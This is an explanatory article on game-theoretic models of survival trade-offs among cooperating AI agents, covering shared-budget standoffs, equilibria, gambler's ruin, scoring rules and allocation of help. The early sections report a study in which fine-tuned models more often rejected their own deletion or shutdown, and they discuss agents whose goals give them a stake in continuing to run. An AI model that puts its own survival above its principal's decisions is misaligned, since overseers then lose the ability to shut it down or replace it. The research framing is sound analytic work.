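# Game-theoretic models of survival trade-offs among cooperating AI agents

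## What survival means for an AI agent, and the game theory needed

Game-theoretic models of survival trade-offs describe situations where several AI agents work together and a choice that helps one keep running lowers another's chance of doing so. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task, memory and budget. A survival payoff depends on whether an agent or group of agents can still act at a later time. Failure is the event after which an agent can no longer act in the game.

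Suppose two instances work for the same principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. One repairs a program and the other writes its manual. They share a budget of 100 units of processor time. Each task is equally likely to need 40 units or 60, and neither agent knows which in advance. Three times in four, the budget covers both tasks. Otherwise both tasks need 60 units, so once each agent has spent 40, each needs all 20 that remain. If both continue at the same pace, each gets 10 more units and neither finishes. If one stops, the other finishes, so the principal would want one of them to stop. Whether either agent has a reason to stop depends on what stopping does to it.

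### The things that can survive

A running instance is the most fragile candidate because it lasts only as long as a process on some machine. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agents at first kept everything in one container, an isolated software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session (the log of everything that had happened in the run) was lost too. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, so a new process can now fetch it after a crash and resume from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log is enough to reconstruct a whole run at any point.

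The process ends in both designs, and in the old one its work is lost too. The new design saves the state, so the work can resume after a delay. Some loss remains, because a log cannot restore compute already used, and a task with a deadline may expire before anyone restarts it.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are even more durable, and many instances can run from one set. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that withdrawing a model need not be permanent. Retiring a model therefore doesn't mean deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. If a particular instance's log is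 lost, however, the kept weights can start a new run but can't continue the old one.

An agent's task can also outlast the instance that began it. If a replacement continues from the log, the task may be nearly as likely to be completed as before. A group or service can likewise outlast its members. For example, a pool of ten interchangeable instances keeps answering requests after it loses one. But the group or service can also fail as a whole. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine companies run by AI systems and expect the badly organised ones to run out of money and compute.

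Arbel and colleagues suggest a way to decide which of these should be assigned the payoff, which is to identify the agent by its goals. They come to the question from law, where a penalty deters only if it falls on the right agent. If all instances of a model share one set of goals, an instance has no reason to resist the end of its conversation, because the others go on pursuing those goals. But if each conversation has its own goals, ending it is a loss. They add that some goals are indexical, meaning that they count as met only if the agent itself meets them. A climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend does it. In a team, an agent with an indexical goal therefore loses something when a colleague completes its task, even if the principal loses nothing.

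There is some experimental evidence that this depends on training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements that "I" refers to the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The statements included a condition for ending (the weights-self ends when no copy of the weights exists anywhere, the instance-self when its process ends) but no preferences or value judgments. The models then answered questions about proposed changes to their deployment. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of every copy 45 percentage points more often than models without this fine-tuning, and those trained to identify with the instance rejected termination of the process 52 points more often. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell.

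In another test, models were asked to approve shutting down their deployment and giving their work to a substitute. Models with a weights-self approved 74% of the time if the substitute was identical and 18% if it was unrelated. The models were choosing between labelled options in a written scenario, so the results are weak evidence of how hard an agent would work to avoid being shut down. They do show that the same shutdown can be a large or small loss for the same underlying model, and that a modeller has to state whose survival the numbers measure.

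For the two agents with 20 units left, let each agent's payoff be its chance of finishing its own task. An agent that finishes now gets 1. An agent that stops in an orderly way saves its state, and the principal may later buy more compute and resume it, so let *s* be its chance of eventually finishing. If the budget runs out mid-step, suppose the unsaved work is lost and the chance is 0. An instance that nobody can restore has *s* = 0 even if it stops in an orderly way.

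### Players, strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which in a one-move game is just the move. Here the players are the two instances, and each can yield or continue.

If *s* is 0.6, an agent that yields while the other continues gets 0.6, and the other gets 1. If both continue, both get 0. If both yield, the system that runs them picks one at random to go on while the other waits, so each gets 0.8 on average.

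A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This game has two obvious equilibria, in which one agent yields and the other continues. The yielding agent would fall from 0.6 to 0 if it continued too, and its partner would fall from 1 to 0.8 if it yielded too. Two copies of one model that have similar instructions and cannot communicate have no way to decide which of these equilibria to play.

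In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, each yielding with probability 3/4, which is called a mixed strategy. Against such a partner, yielding brings 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.75 on average and continuing brings 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, so neither agent can do better by changing its probability. One time in sixteen, both continue and both tasks are lost.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from the mixed equilibrium to both agents yielding is a Pareto improvement because it raises each agent's payoff from 0.75 to 0.8. But both yielding is not an equilibrium, because an agent that expects its partner to yield does best to continue. The general problem is usually called a social dilemma, which Stark (2010) defines as a situation with an equilibrium that allows a Pareto improvement.

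The team optimum is a different standard. It is the result the agents would choose if they all shared one goal. If that goal is to maximize the expected number of finished tasks, the best result is for one agent to yield and the other to continue, which gives 1.6, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium. But the agent that yields drops from 0.75 to 0.6. Most of the difficulty in survival trade-offs arises because the best result for the team can leave a member worse off.

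### Four kinds of two-player game

The budget game is symmetric, meaning that both agents have the same options and the same payoffs. Ignoring ties, symmetric games with two players and two strategies fall into four classes. Wakeley and Nowak (2019), in *A two-player iterated survival game*, classify them by four payoffs. A player gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its partner defects, *c* if it defects and its partner cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is the strategy that does better when both players adopt it, so *a* > *d*. The class then depends on the best reply to a cooperator, found by comparing *a* with *c*, and the best reply to a defector, found by comparing *b* with *d*.

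| Game | Inequalities | Chance of surviving one round (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Equilibria without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | *a* < *c*, *b* < *d* | 0.97, 0.94, 0.99, 0.95 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | *a* > *c*, *b* < *d* | 0.99, 0.94, 0.97, 0.97 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Hawk-Dove | *a* < *c*, *b* > *d* | 0.97, 0.95, 0.99, 0.94 | one cooperates, the other defects |
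| Harmony Game | *a* > *c*, *b* > *d* | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97, 0.94 | both cooperate |

The first three rows use example numbers from Wakeley and Nowak, and the last row is an added illustration. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's chance of survival whatever its partner does, by two percentage points against a cooperator and one against a defector. Both players therefore defect and survive with probability 0.95, although each would have had 0.97 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes this ordering of payoffs as T > R > P > S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. It traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. They seem to have seen it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

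In the Stag Hunt, two hunters together can bring down a stag but one alone can't, so each should go for the stag only if it is confident that the other will too. In Hawk-Dove, each player does best by yielding to an aggressive partner and being aggressive towards one that yields, and the worst outcome comes when both are aggressive. The Harmony Game poses no dilemma, because cooperating is the better choice whether or not the partner cooperates.

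If yielding counts as cooperation, the budget game has *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, which makes it Hawk-Dove. Without the saved state (*s* = 0), the payoffs become 0.5, 0, 1 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because continuing is never worse than yielding and sometimes better. An agent that would have yielded in the original game therefore no longer has a self-interested reason to do so.

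Better backups don't always make yielding more attractive, because an agent's reason to yield comes from the gap between an orderly stop and a disorderly one. If the log survives a crash as well as an orderly stop, as in Anthropic's later design, *d* rises to 0.6 along with *b*. An agent again loses nothing by continuing, and the game is again a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, though a milder one, since a collision now leaves each agent with 0.6.

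### Absorbing states and gambler's ruin

All this concerns a single-step game, meaning one round considered without its effects on later rounds. Survival differs from most payoffs because a player who loses it drops out of every later round and so cannot make up the loss. In probability theory, such a failure is an absorbing state, a state that cannot be left once it is entered. An agent with a 0.97 chance of surviving each round has only a 22% chance of surviving fifty (0.97 multiplied by itself fifty times). A paused instance that the principal can resume is not in an absorbing state, but deleting its only log would put it in one.

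When a partner can also fail, the chain of events needs more states. *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2021) uses three for each individual: alive with a partner, alive alone, and dead. These states form the basic structure of the iterated survival game, which can belong to a different class from its single-step game.

The oldest model with absorbing states is gambler's ruin, which Blaise Pascal put to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. It suits agents that live on a reserve, the stock of budget, energy or compute that keeps an agent running. Suppose an agent holds 3 units. Each round it gains or loses one unit with equal chances, fails at 0, and is safe for good at 10. Write *f*(*r*) for its chance of reaching safety from a reserve of *r*. One round later it will hold *r* − 1 or *r* + 1, so

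*f*(*r*) = ½ *f*(*r* − 1) + ½ *f*(*r* + 1), with *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(10) = 1.

Each value is the average of its neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line and *f*(*r*) = *r*/10. The agent has a 30% chance.

If the odds are uneven and the agent wins a round with probability *p*, let *k* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The chance becomes (*k*^*r* − 1)/(*k*^*R* − 1), where *R* is the safe level. At *p* = 0.45 the agent's 30% falls to about 13%, and at *p* = 0.55 it rises to about 52%. Small biases matter a good deal, and their effect increases as reserves grow. If both amounts are doubled, so that the agent starts with 6 units and needs 20, its chance is still 30% in the fair game but about 4% at *p* = 0.45 and 71% at *p* = 0.55.

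The same approach also gives the expected time to absorption. *Game-driven random walks* (Krivonosov, Tikhomirov and Denisov, 2021) sets out the standard method: collecting the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states in a matrix *Q*, computing (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, and adding up the row for the starting state. For the fair game that starts at 3, the expected time is 21 rounds. An agent that will probably fail can therefore still run for many rounds first.

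### From gamblers to games against nature

In gambler's ruin, the players make no decisions. Krivonosov and colleagues trace the next step, "games of survival", to two 1952 notes by Hausner and Peisakoff. In these games, the players' choices control the odds of each round. Milnor and Shapley studied the idea in depth at RAND in *On Games of Survival* (1956). Two players with limited resources repeat a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses, until one of them is ruined.

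When players have control, unlike in the gambling version, play may go on forever with both still solvent. Saving oneself and ruining one's opponent are then different aims, so the theory needs a payoff for the case in which both survive. Milnor and Shapley proved that this payoff makes no difference if every round moves some money. If some rounds can leave both fortunes unchanged, it may change the value of the game and the best way to play. They also found that when reserves are large compared with the stakes of a round, playing each round for the best guaranteed expected gain is nearly the best way to survive, so survival payoffs mostly change behaviour when reserves are small.

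Their players are enemies, though, and a ruined opponent counts as a win. Cooperating agents need a model in which both can survive and both benefit, and the closest one came from biology. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) had already studied decisions made against an indifferent environment. Biologists took up the phrase in the 1960s, and in 1988 Eshel and Weinshall described pairs of animals whose payoffs are probabilities of survival and who may have to go on alone if the partner dies. In later models, which Wakeley and Nowak review, pairs defend themselves against repeated attacks by a predator, and in some of these models helping benefits the helper only when there are many attacks. *Survivor's dilemma*, which treats the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma as survival rates, identifies one reason: a cheated partner dies early and leaves the cheater exposed.

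Economists had their own branch of the subject by 1959, with Shubik and Thompson's *Games of economic survival*, and mathematicians developed stochastic games, in which the players' moves also affect the next state of the game. Anyone who models AI agents has to combine parts from all these fields, which use different names for the same ideas. Absorption in probability theory is called ruin in gambling and death in biology. In recent work on AI systems, the usual term is shutdown, which covers both stops an agent can come back from and those it can't.

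## Choosing how survival is scored

Anyone who models survival has to choose how to score it. For the same agents facing the same risks, a gamble can be the best choice under one scoring rule, while doing nothing is best under another. Agents and groups also need separate scores, because an agent may care only about whether its own run continues, while its principal cares about how many of ten agents are still working.

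### One agent

Suppose an agent has ten rounds and uses one of three modes. Waiting produces nothing and carries no risk. Careful work produces one unit per round, and the agent survives each round with probability 0.99. Fast work produces two units per round, but the agent survives each round with probability 0.90. A round's output counts only if the agent survives that round.

Let *S* be the chance that the agent is still running after ten rounds, and *W* its expected total output. Careful work gives *S* = 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and *W* = 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰ = 9.47. Fast work gives *S* = 0.349 and *W* = 11.72, and waiting gives *S* = 1 and *W* = 0.

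| Scoring rule | Formula | Best mode in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is the whole payoff | *S* | wait |
| Reward until failure | *W* | fast |
| Weighted sum | *W* + *λS* | fast if *λ* is below 4.1, careful from there to 99, wait above 99 |
| Minimum survival probability | highest *W* with *S* ≥ *m* | careful if *m* = 0.9 |
| Survival before reward | highest *S*, with *W* only to break ties | wait |

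If survival is the whole payoff, as in the iterated survival game, an agent has no reason to do its task unless doing so helps keep it running. A prediction that agents will be idle may therefore result only from leaving the task out of the payoff.

This payoff doesn't always make an agent cautious, either. An agent that cares only about survival should take bigger risks when the odds are against it and smaller ones when they are in its favour. In the gambler's ruin example, an agent that has 3 units, needs 10 and wins each round with probability 0.45 has a 13% chance of survival if it stakes one unit at a time. If it can choose its stakes and always bets everything it has, or only what it still needs if that is less, its chance rises to 24% because the bad odds apply over fewer rounds. At a winning probability of 0.55, the same bold betting lowers its chance from 52% to 37%.

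The score also needs a time horizon. *A Tale of Two (and More) Altruists* (De Bruyne, Randon-Furling and Redner, 2021) compares people who share their wealth with people who don't, in a model where wealth moves at random with no upward trend. Everyone eventually goes bankrupt, although the average time until then is infinite. The chance of surviving forever is therefore zero under every strategy and can't be used to rank them, so the paper compares the chance of lasting until a given time.

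Counting reward until failure values survival indirectly, because an agent that has failed earns nothing more. The incentive to be careful therefore depends on how much is left to earn. If the agent expects *V* units from the rounds after this one, careful work now is worth 0.99(1 + *V*) and fast work is worth 0.90(2 + *V*), so careful work is better only when *V* is above 9. Over ten rounds, an agent that can change modes does best by working carefully for the first three and fast for the last seven. It then earns an expected 12.05 units and has a 46% chance of surviving to the end. Over fifty rounds, an agent that has to keep to one mode earns an expected 39.1 units with careful work and 17.9 with fast work.

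Economists know this rule from the theory of dividends, where a company's owners want to take out as much profit as they can before the company goes bankrupt. *Fiscal stimulus as an optimal control problem* (2014) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which the owners may withdraw the whole reserve at once ("take the money and run") and bankrupt the company immediately. Owners can also set a barrier and pay out whatever rises above it. The reserve then never exceeds the barrier, so a long enough run of bad luck will empty it. A higher barrier helps, and *Optimal dividend and investing control of a insurance company* (2010) derives a lower bound on the probability of bankruptcy that falls as the barrier rises. An AI agent scored on output has a similar reason to turn its reserve into output, so the rule is misleading if the principal needs the agent for something else afterwards.

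A weighted sum accounts for that later use through a weight *λ*, the value of an intact agent at the end, in units of output. *λ* should cover only the value of survival after the tenth round, since *W* already includes the value of surviving until then. The drawback is that the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at particular weights. It works fast at *λ* = 4 but carefully at *λ* = 5, so a modeller who picks the weight without measuring anything largely determines the result.

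When the principal always rescues its agents, it makes more sense to penalize rescue than failure. *Different topological solution structures in a two-dimensional controlled ruin problem* (2023) describes a scheme of this kind by Kulenko and Schmidli, in which a company must receive new capital whenever its reserve would otherwise fall below zero. The company's score is the expected value of its dividends minus *φ* times the capital injected, with *φ* greater than 1 and later payments discounted. Under this rule, a well-funded agent and one that needs constant rescue both survive, but they get different scores.

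A designer who sets a minimum survival probability doesn't have to decide how much survival is worth relative to other goals. But risk within the limit doesn't lower the agent's score, so the agent has no reason to be safer than the minimum requires. The minimum also has to cover the right period. An agent that meets a 0.9 minimum on each of ten successive jobs may have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If it recalculates its chances after every round it survives, it can take the full permitted risk again each time.

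Ranking survival strictly before reward is the most extreme rule. One extra chance in a billion of surviving outweighs any amount of output, so output matters only when two plans are equally safe. This can be reasonable where many plans guarantee survival. *Optimal Cash Transfers and Microinsurance to Reduce Social Protection Costs* (2025) requires that a household's capital never fall below a critical threshold, then looks for the cheapest transfers that ensure this. Where every useful plan carries some risk, agents following the rule mostly wait. A modeller can soften the rule by treating all chances above some level as equal, but this turns it into the minimum-probability rule.

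### A group

Suppose agent A has a 0.5 chance of survival and agent B a 0.2 chance, and their failures are independent. The principal can help one of them, raising A's chance to 0.7 or B's to 0.35. There are four common ways to score the result.

| Group score | Formula | No help | Help A | Help B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | *p*A × *p*B | 0.10 | 0.14 | **0.175** |
| Expected number of survivors | *p*A + *p*B | 0.70 | **0.90** | 0.85 |
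| At least one survives | 1 − (1 − *p*A)(1 − *p*B) | 0.60 | **0.76** | 0.675 |
| Worst-off agent's chance | the smaller of *p*A and *p*B | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.35** |

Each gain raises the expected number of survivors by its own size, 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B. If both agents have to survive, a gain helps only when the other agent also survives, so A's is worth 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 and B's is worth 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. If one survivor is enough, a gain helps only when the other agent fails, so A's is worth 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 and B's is worth 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.

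The same comparison works for any two independent agents. When both must survive, help should go to the agent whose chance of survival rises by the larger proportion (40% for A, 75% for B). When only one needs to survive, it should go to the agent whose chance of *failure* falls by the larger proportion (40% for A, about 19% for B). So if help would add the same amount to either agent's chance of survival, it should go to the agent less likely to survive when both are needed, and to the one more likely to survive when one is enough. In that case, the expected number of survivors is the same whichever agent gets the help.

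The right score depends on what the principal needs. If each agent does one stage of a job and has no replacement, all of them have to survive. For a service that any one instance can run, one survivor is enough. The expected number of survivors suits agents with separate tasks of equal value. The worst-off agent's chance of survival is more of a fairness rule, suited, for example, to agents working for different principals who have paid for the same service. Its weakness is that one extra percentage point for B would count for more than forty points for A.

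*Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks* (Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2020) studies the last two of these scores for families who may suffer sudden losses. One objective minimises the expected number of families that fall below a welfare threshold, and the other minimises the most vulnerable family's risk of falling below it. The expected number is easier to work with, but it may not be what people want. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) observes that many policies chosen in practice are hard to explain if people care only about the expected total harm.

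Group size also affects which score is useful. If 100 agents each have an independent 0.97 chance of surviving, all of them survive less than 5% of the time, while at least one survives almost certainly. If a service needs, say, 90 of them, a principal learns little from either number, and the score should be the probability that at least 90 survive.

Linked failures also change the results. Suppose a single shock hits both agents and only its size is uncertain, so that B fails whenever A does. The chance that both survive is then the smaller of their individual survival probabilities, and the chance that at least one survives is the larger. Before any help, the chance that both survive is 0.20 rather than the 0.10 it would be with independent failures, and the chance that at least one survives is 0.50 rather than 0.60. The expected number of survivors stays at 0.70 because it is always the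 sum of those two chances. Two instances on one server, or two copies of a model with the same weakness, are closer to this case than to independence. If a principal needs only one survivor, running the agents on separate servers may therefore do more good than helping either agent.

### The team optimum as a benchmark

The team optimum is the plan with the highest group score among those the agents could carry out. The modeller uses it as a benchmark rather than a prediction, comparing it with the Nash equilibria to see how much the group loses because its members have different goals.

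The budget game from the previous section, in which an agent that yields keeps a 0.6 chance of finishing later, shows how far this depends on the score. Counting a finished task as survival gives these scores:

| Outcome | Expected tasks finished | Both finished | At least one finished | Worst-off agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yields, the other continues (equilibrium) | 1.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
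| Each yields with probability 3/4 (equilibrium) | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Both yield and the system picks one at random | 1.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |

The equilibrium in which one agent yields is a team optimum on the first three scores. On the worst-off agent's chance of survival, it ranks last, below even the equilibrium in which the two agents sometimes wreck both tasks. Neither equilibrium reaches the best available chance of 0.80. A claim that agents "fall short of the team optimum" is therefore hard to interpret unless the modeller names the score.

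The benchmark should also use only the information and moves that the real agents have. If the imagined team knows in advance which task will need 60 units and the real agents don't, part of the gap comes from missing information, and changing the agents' goals wouldn't close that part. Rewarding every agent with the group's score removes the conflict between their goals, but they may still fail to coordinate.

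### Limited help for two agents

In the example of A and B, the principal helps once. A scheduler that hands out compute can move its help between agents as their reserves change, which makes the best policy much harder to find. Mathematicians have studied a simple version in which each reserve follows Brownian motion, the continuous form of gambler's ruin, where a quantity moves up and down at random in tiny steps. Help is drift, a steady average gain added to the random movement. An agent with reserve *x* that permanently receives one unit of drift has probability 1 − e^(−2*x*) of never failing, which is 86% for a reserve of 1. Without drift, it is certain to fail eventually.

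*The Advantage of Capitalism vs. Socialism Depends on the Criterion* (McKean and Shepp, 2005) presents this as a question about taxes. A government can give tax breaks to richer companies, or to weaker ones in the hope of keeping them alive. The paper concludes that the better policy depends on the criterion used to judge it. In the model, two companies face independent random shocks, and the government divides one unit of drift between them at every moment.

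They proved that if the aim is for both companies to survive forever, the one with the smaller reserve should always get all the help. For reserves *x* and *y*, with *z* the smaller of the two, the best possible chance is

1 − e^(−2*z*) − 2*z*e^(−(*x* + *y*)).

If each company has a reserve of 1, the best policy gives a 59% chance that both survive. A permanent even split would give each company half a unit of drift and a 63% chance of surviving, so both would survive only 40% of the time. The best policy does better because it moves help to whichever company is in danger, while an even split keeps sending help to a company that has become safe. If one company's reserve is 3 instead of 1, the chance that both survive under the best policy rises to 83%, close to the 86% that the weaker company would have with all the help to itself.

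When the aim is for at least one company to survive, McKean and Shepp concluded from numerical work alone that it is best to help the stronger company while both are poor and the weaker one once either is rich. *Different topological solution structures in a two-dimensional controlled ruin problem* proves that this is wrong and that the stronger company should get all the help at every moment. The result may seem obvious, since a second survivor adds nothing to the score, but the proof is long and nobody seems to have found a simple one.

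Nobody has proved which policy maximizes the expected number of survivors. Calculations in the 2023 paper suggest helping the stronger company while both reserves are small, and the weaker one once at least one reserve is large. A plausible reason is that two very poor companies are unlikely to both survive, so it is better to concentrate on one, while a rich company hardly needs help, so the weaker one can gain more. When the paper's calculations use other weights for "exactly one survives" and "both survive", the region in which the stronger company gets the help grows as the weight on a single survivor increases.

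*Ruin probability in a two-dimensional model with correlated Brownian motions* (Grandits and Klein, 2020) allows the shocks to the two companies to be correlated and the transfers to exceed a company's income, so that the donor's reserve shrinks on average. Full support for the weaker company is still best for joint survival. If the shocks are identical and each reserve is 1, the paper's method gives a 63% chance that both survive, compared with 59% for independent shocks. Linked failures had the same effect on A and B.

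If one company's reserve fluctuates much less than the other's, the border between helping one and helping the other is a curve rather than the line where the reserves are equal. A scheduler that looks only at remaining budgets could then help the wrong agent. *On the Joint Survival Probability of Two Collaborating Firms* (Ankirchner, Hesse and Klein, 2024) finds that if the companies can also choose how much risk each carries, their best joint chance of survival depends only on the risk-adjusted return of the two together and the highest risk-adjusted return that each can reach.

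### Limited help for many agents

David Aldous asked the same question about a large group in 2002. In his "Up the River" problem, *K* agents all start with a reserve of 1. Their reserves follow independent Brownian motions, and an agent that reaches 0 is out for good. The group still has only one unit of drift, which can be divided among the survivors in any way at any time. The aim is for as many agents as possible to survive forever. Aldous conjectured that for large groups the best strategy is to give all the drift to the laggard, the surviving agent with the smallest reserve.

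Tang and Tsai (2015), in *Optimal Surviving Strategy for Drifted Brownian Motions with Absorption*, proved him right. Helping the laggard leaves about (4/√π)√*K*, or 2.26√*K*, survivors. They also proved that no strategy can do noticeably better. As *K* grows, the probability that the number of survivors divided by √*K* exceeds 4/√π by more than a small margin goes to zero very quickly, and the margin also shrinks to zero. The formula gives about 23 survivors out of 100 agents and about 226 (2.3%) out of 10,000.

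The formulas also show where the number comes from. With no help, about (2/√π)√*K* agents would still be running at time *K*/2, although all of them would fail later. Help adds most to that number when it goes to an agent whose reserve is close to zero, because a little extra reserve then makes the most difference to the chance of still running at a given later time. If all the help up to time *K*/2 goes to agents on the verge of failing, it adds another (2/√π)√*K*, for a total of (4/√π)√*K*. Since failed agents never return, the final number can't be higher.

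The laggard strategy reaches this limit because the group goes through two phases. In the first, too many agents are near zero for one unit of drift to save them, and most of the agents the strategy helps fail anyway. At about time *K*/2, few enough agents remain for the help to push the rear of the group away from zero, and almost none fail after that.

The theorem applies to large groups, and it shows only that any advantage of another strategy is small compared with √*K*. For ten agents, another strategy could still be slightly better. With two agents, the calculations above suggest that the stronger should get the help if both are very poor, even though the aim is the same. The amount of help also matters. The share of survivors falls towards zero as the group grows because one unit of help has to serve everyone. If the principal could supply one unit per agent, 86% would survive with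 an equal split.

Several assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The scheduler sees every reserve exactly and can move help instantly at no cost. All agents face shocks of the same size, and a rich agent grows no faster than a poor one. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) drops this last assumption. In its model, people who are better off gain more from help and lose less without it. The paper compares helping those in greatest need with helping wherever the immediate gain is largest. Helping the neediest gives the better long-run result if it is possible in principle to keep everyone's welfare from falling below zero. If some people will decline without limit whatever the policy does, helping where the gain is largest works better. This second case applies to a principal with more failing agents than it can save.

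Failures can also spread when agents depend on one another's output, so the weakest agent may matter less than one that many others rely on. *Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis* (2021) studies people who owe each other money, so that one person's loss becomes another's, and finds that the best allocation of a limited number of payments is computationally intractable. No simple rule like "help the weakest" therefore gives the best allocation in every case, and a planner has to rely on approximations.

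### A survival constraint in a team of robots

*The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combines a score for the team with a minimum survival probability for each robot. The robots deliver aid in a war zone, travelling between sites on roads that each have a probability that a robot survives the trip. A lost robot visits no further sites. The problem is to choose a route for each of *K* robots that maximizes the expected number of sites visited by at least one of them, while every robot reaches its final destination with probability at least *m*.

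Their small example has five sites, two robots and *m* = 0.75. Both robots start at site 1 and must return there. The first goes through sites 3, 5 and 2 and returns with probability 0.794. Alone, it visits 3.88 sites on average, counting the start. The second goes through sites 4, 5 and 2, and together they visit an average of 4.905 different sites. Each reaches site 5 with probability 0.96, so at least one does with probability 1 − 0.04² = 0.9984. A third robot could add less than 0.1 to the average, since there are only five sites.

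These diminishing returns make the problem manageable. It is too hard to solve exactly for large networks, so Jorgensen and colleagues choose routes one at a time, always taking the one that adds most to the team's score. To check whether a site is within reach, they replace each survival probability with its negative logarithm. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding distances, so an ordinary shortest-path method finds the safest way there and back.

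This one-at-a-time method provably achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−*mq*) of the best possible score, where *q* (at most 1) measures the quality of the routine that finds each single route. With a perfect routine, the guarantee is 53% for *m* = 0.75 and 61% for *m* = 0.95. A stricter survival requirement (a higher *m*) improves the guarantee because the routine partly ignores the chance of losing a robot on the way, which matters less when robots are rarely lost. In simulations, the method scored close to the optimum and could handle 900 sites and 25 robots.

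The constraint limits the risk to each robot but doesn't guarantee how many will return. If 25 robots each have exactly a 0.75 chance of returning and their losses are independent, about six are lost on an average mission, and all 25 return in fewer than one in a thousand missions. A principal that needs most of the robots for a second mission would have to raise *m* or include the number of returning robots in the score.

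## Choosing a model of multi-agent cooperation to start from

A scoring rule defines each agent's goal. A model also has to specify what the agents can do, what they observe, and how one agent's move changes another's chance of failing. Six families of models are candidates, and they represent failure quite differently.

| Family | How failure enters | Solution | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
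| Repeated game | A fixed chance after each round that the whole relationship ends | Nash equilibria, usually a great many | Changing reserves; a survivor who plays on alone |
| Stochastic (Markov) game | An absorbing state, with a chance of entering it that depends on the moves | Nash equilibria in which moves depend on the current state | Players who join later; a way to pick one equilibrium |
| Decentralised partially observable Markov decision process | An absorbing state for each agent, while the others carry on | The joint plan with the highest shared reward | Differences between the agents' goals |
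| Constrained Markov game | A limit on each agent's risk | Equilibria in which every agent keeps within its limit | Any reason to be safer than the limit |
| Coalitional game | A given survival probability for each member | A division of the reward | Moves and timing |
| Evolutionary game | Strategies whose users fail become rarer | Stable shares of each strategy in a population | The reserve and history of a particular agent |

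For a small team, a stochastic game is the best default because it can represent separate goals and failures that depend on the agents' actions. The iterated survival game is a small example.

### The shared-budget game in full

In a stochastic game, the players choose moves, and the game then goes to the next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the moves. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953.

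The budget game so far has been a single-step game with two convenient assumptions: an agent that yields finishes later with probability 0.6, and the system picks one agent at random if both yield. The full form derives the 0.6 and drops the random pick. Suppose that on each day after the budget runs short, 20 more units arrive with probability 0.3, the deadline passes with probability 0.2, and nothing happens with probability 0.5. The game then has these states:

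- **Start.** The agents have 100 units and two untouched tasks. They make no choices yet. With probability 3/4 the budget covers both tasks, and with probability 1/4 they reach the standoff.
- **Standoff.** Twenty units remain and each agent needs all of them. Each agent yields or continues.
- **One waits.** One agent has finished. The other has saved its state and needs 20 new units.
- **Absorbing states.** Both agents have finished, one has finished and the other has failed, or both have failed.

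An agent gets a payoff of 1 when it finishes and nothing otherwise. In the standoff, the moves lead to the next state with these probabilities:

| Moves | Both finish | One finishes, one waits | One finishes, one fails | Standoff again | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One continues, one yields | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

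A waiting agent finishes with probability *s* = 0.3 + 0.5*s*, which gives the familiar 0.6. The standoff still has two equilibria in which one agent continues and the other yields. To find the symmetric one, let *v* be what the standoff is worth to an agent, and *y* the probability that its partner yields. Continuing brings *y*, and yielding brings

*y*(0.3 + 0.5*v*) + (1 − *y*) × 0.6.

Both equal *v* when *y* = *v* = 0.6. Each agent therefore does no better in the standoff than if it let the other go first. They eventually collide with probability 0.16/(1 − 0.18), or about 20%, where 0.16 is the chance that both continue on a given day and 0.18 is the chance that the standoff lasts another day. With the random pick, each agent got 0.75 and they collided one time in sixteen. A modeller who starts from the single-step game could easily overlook how much that small rule helps.

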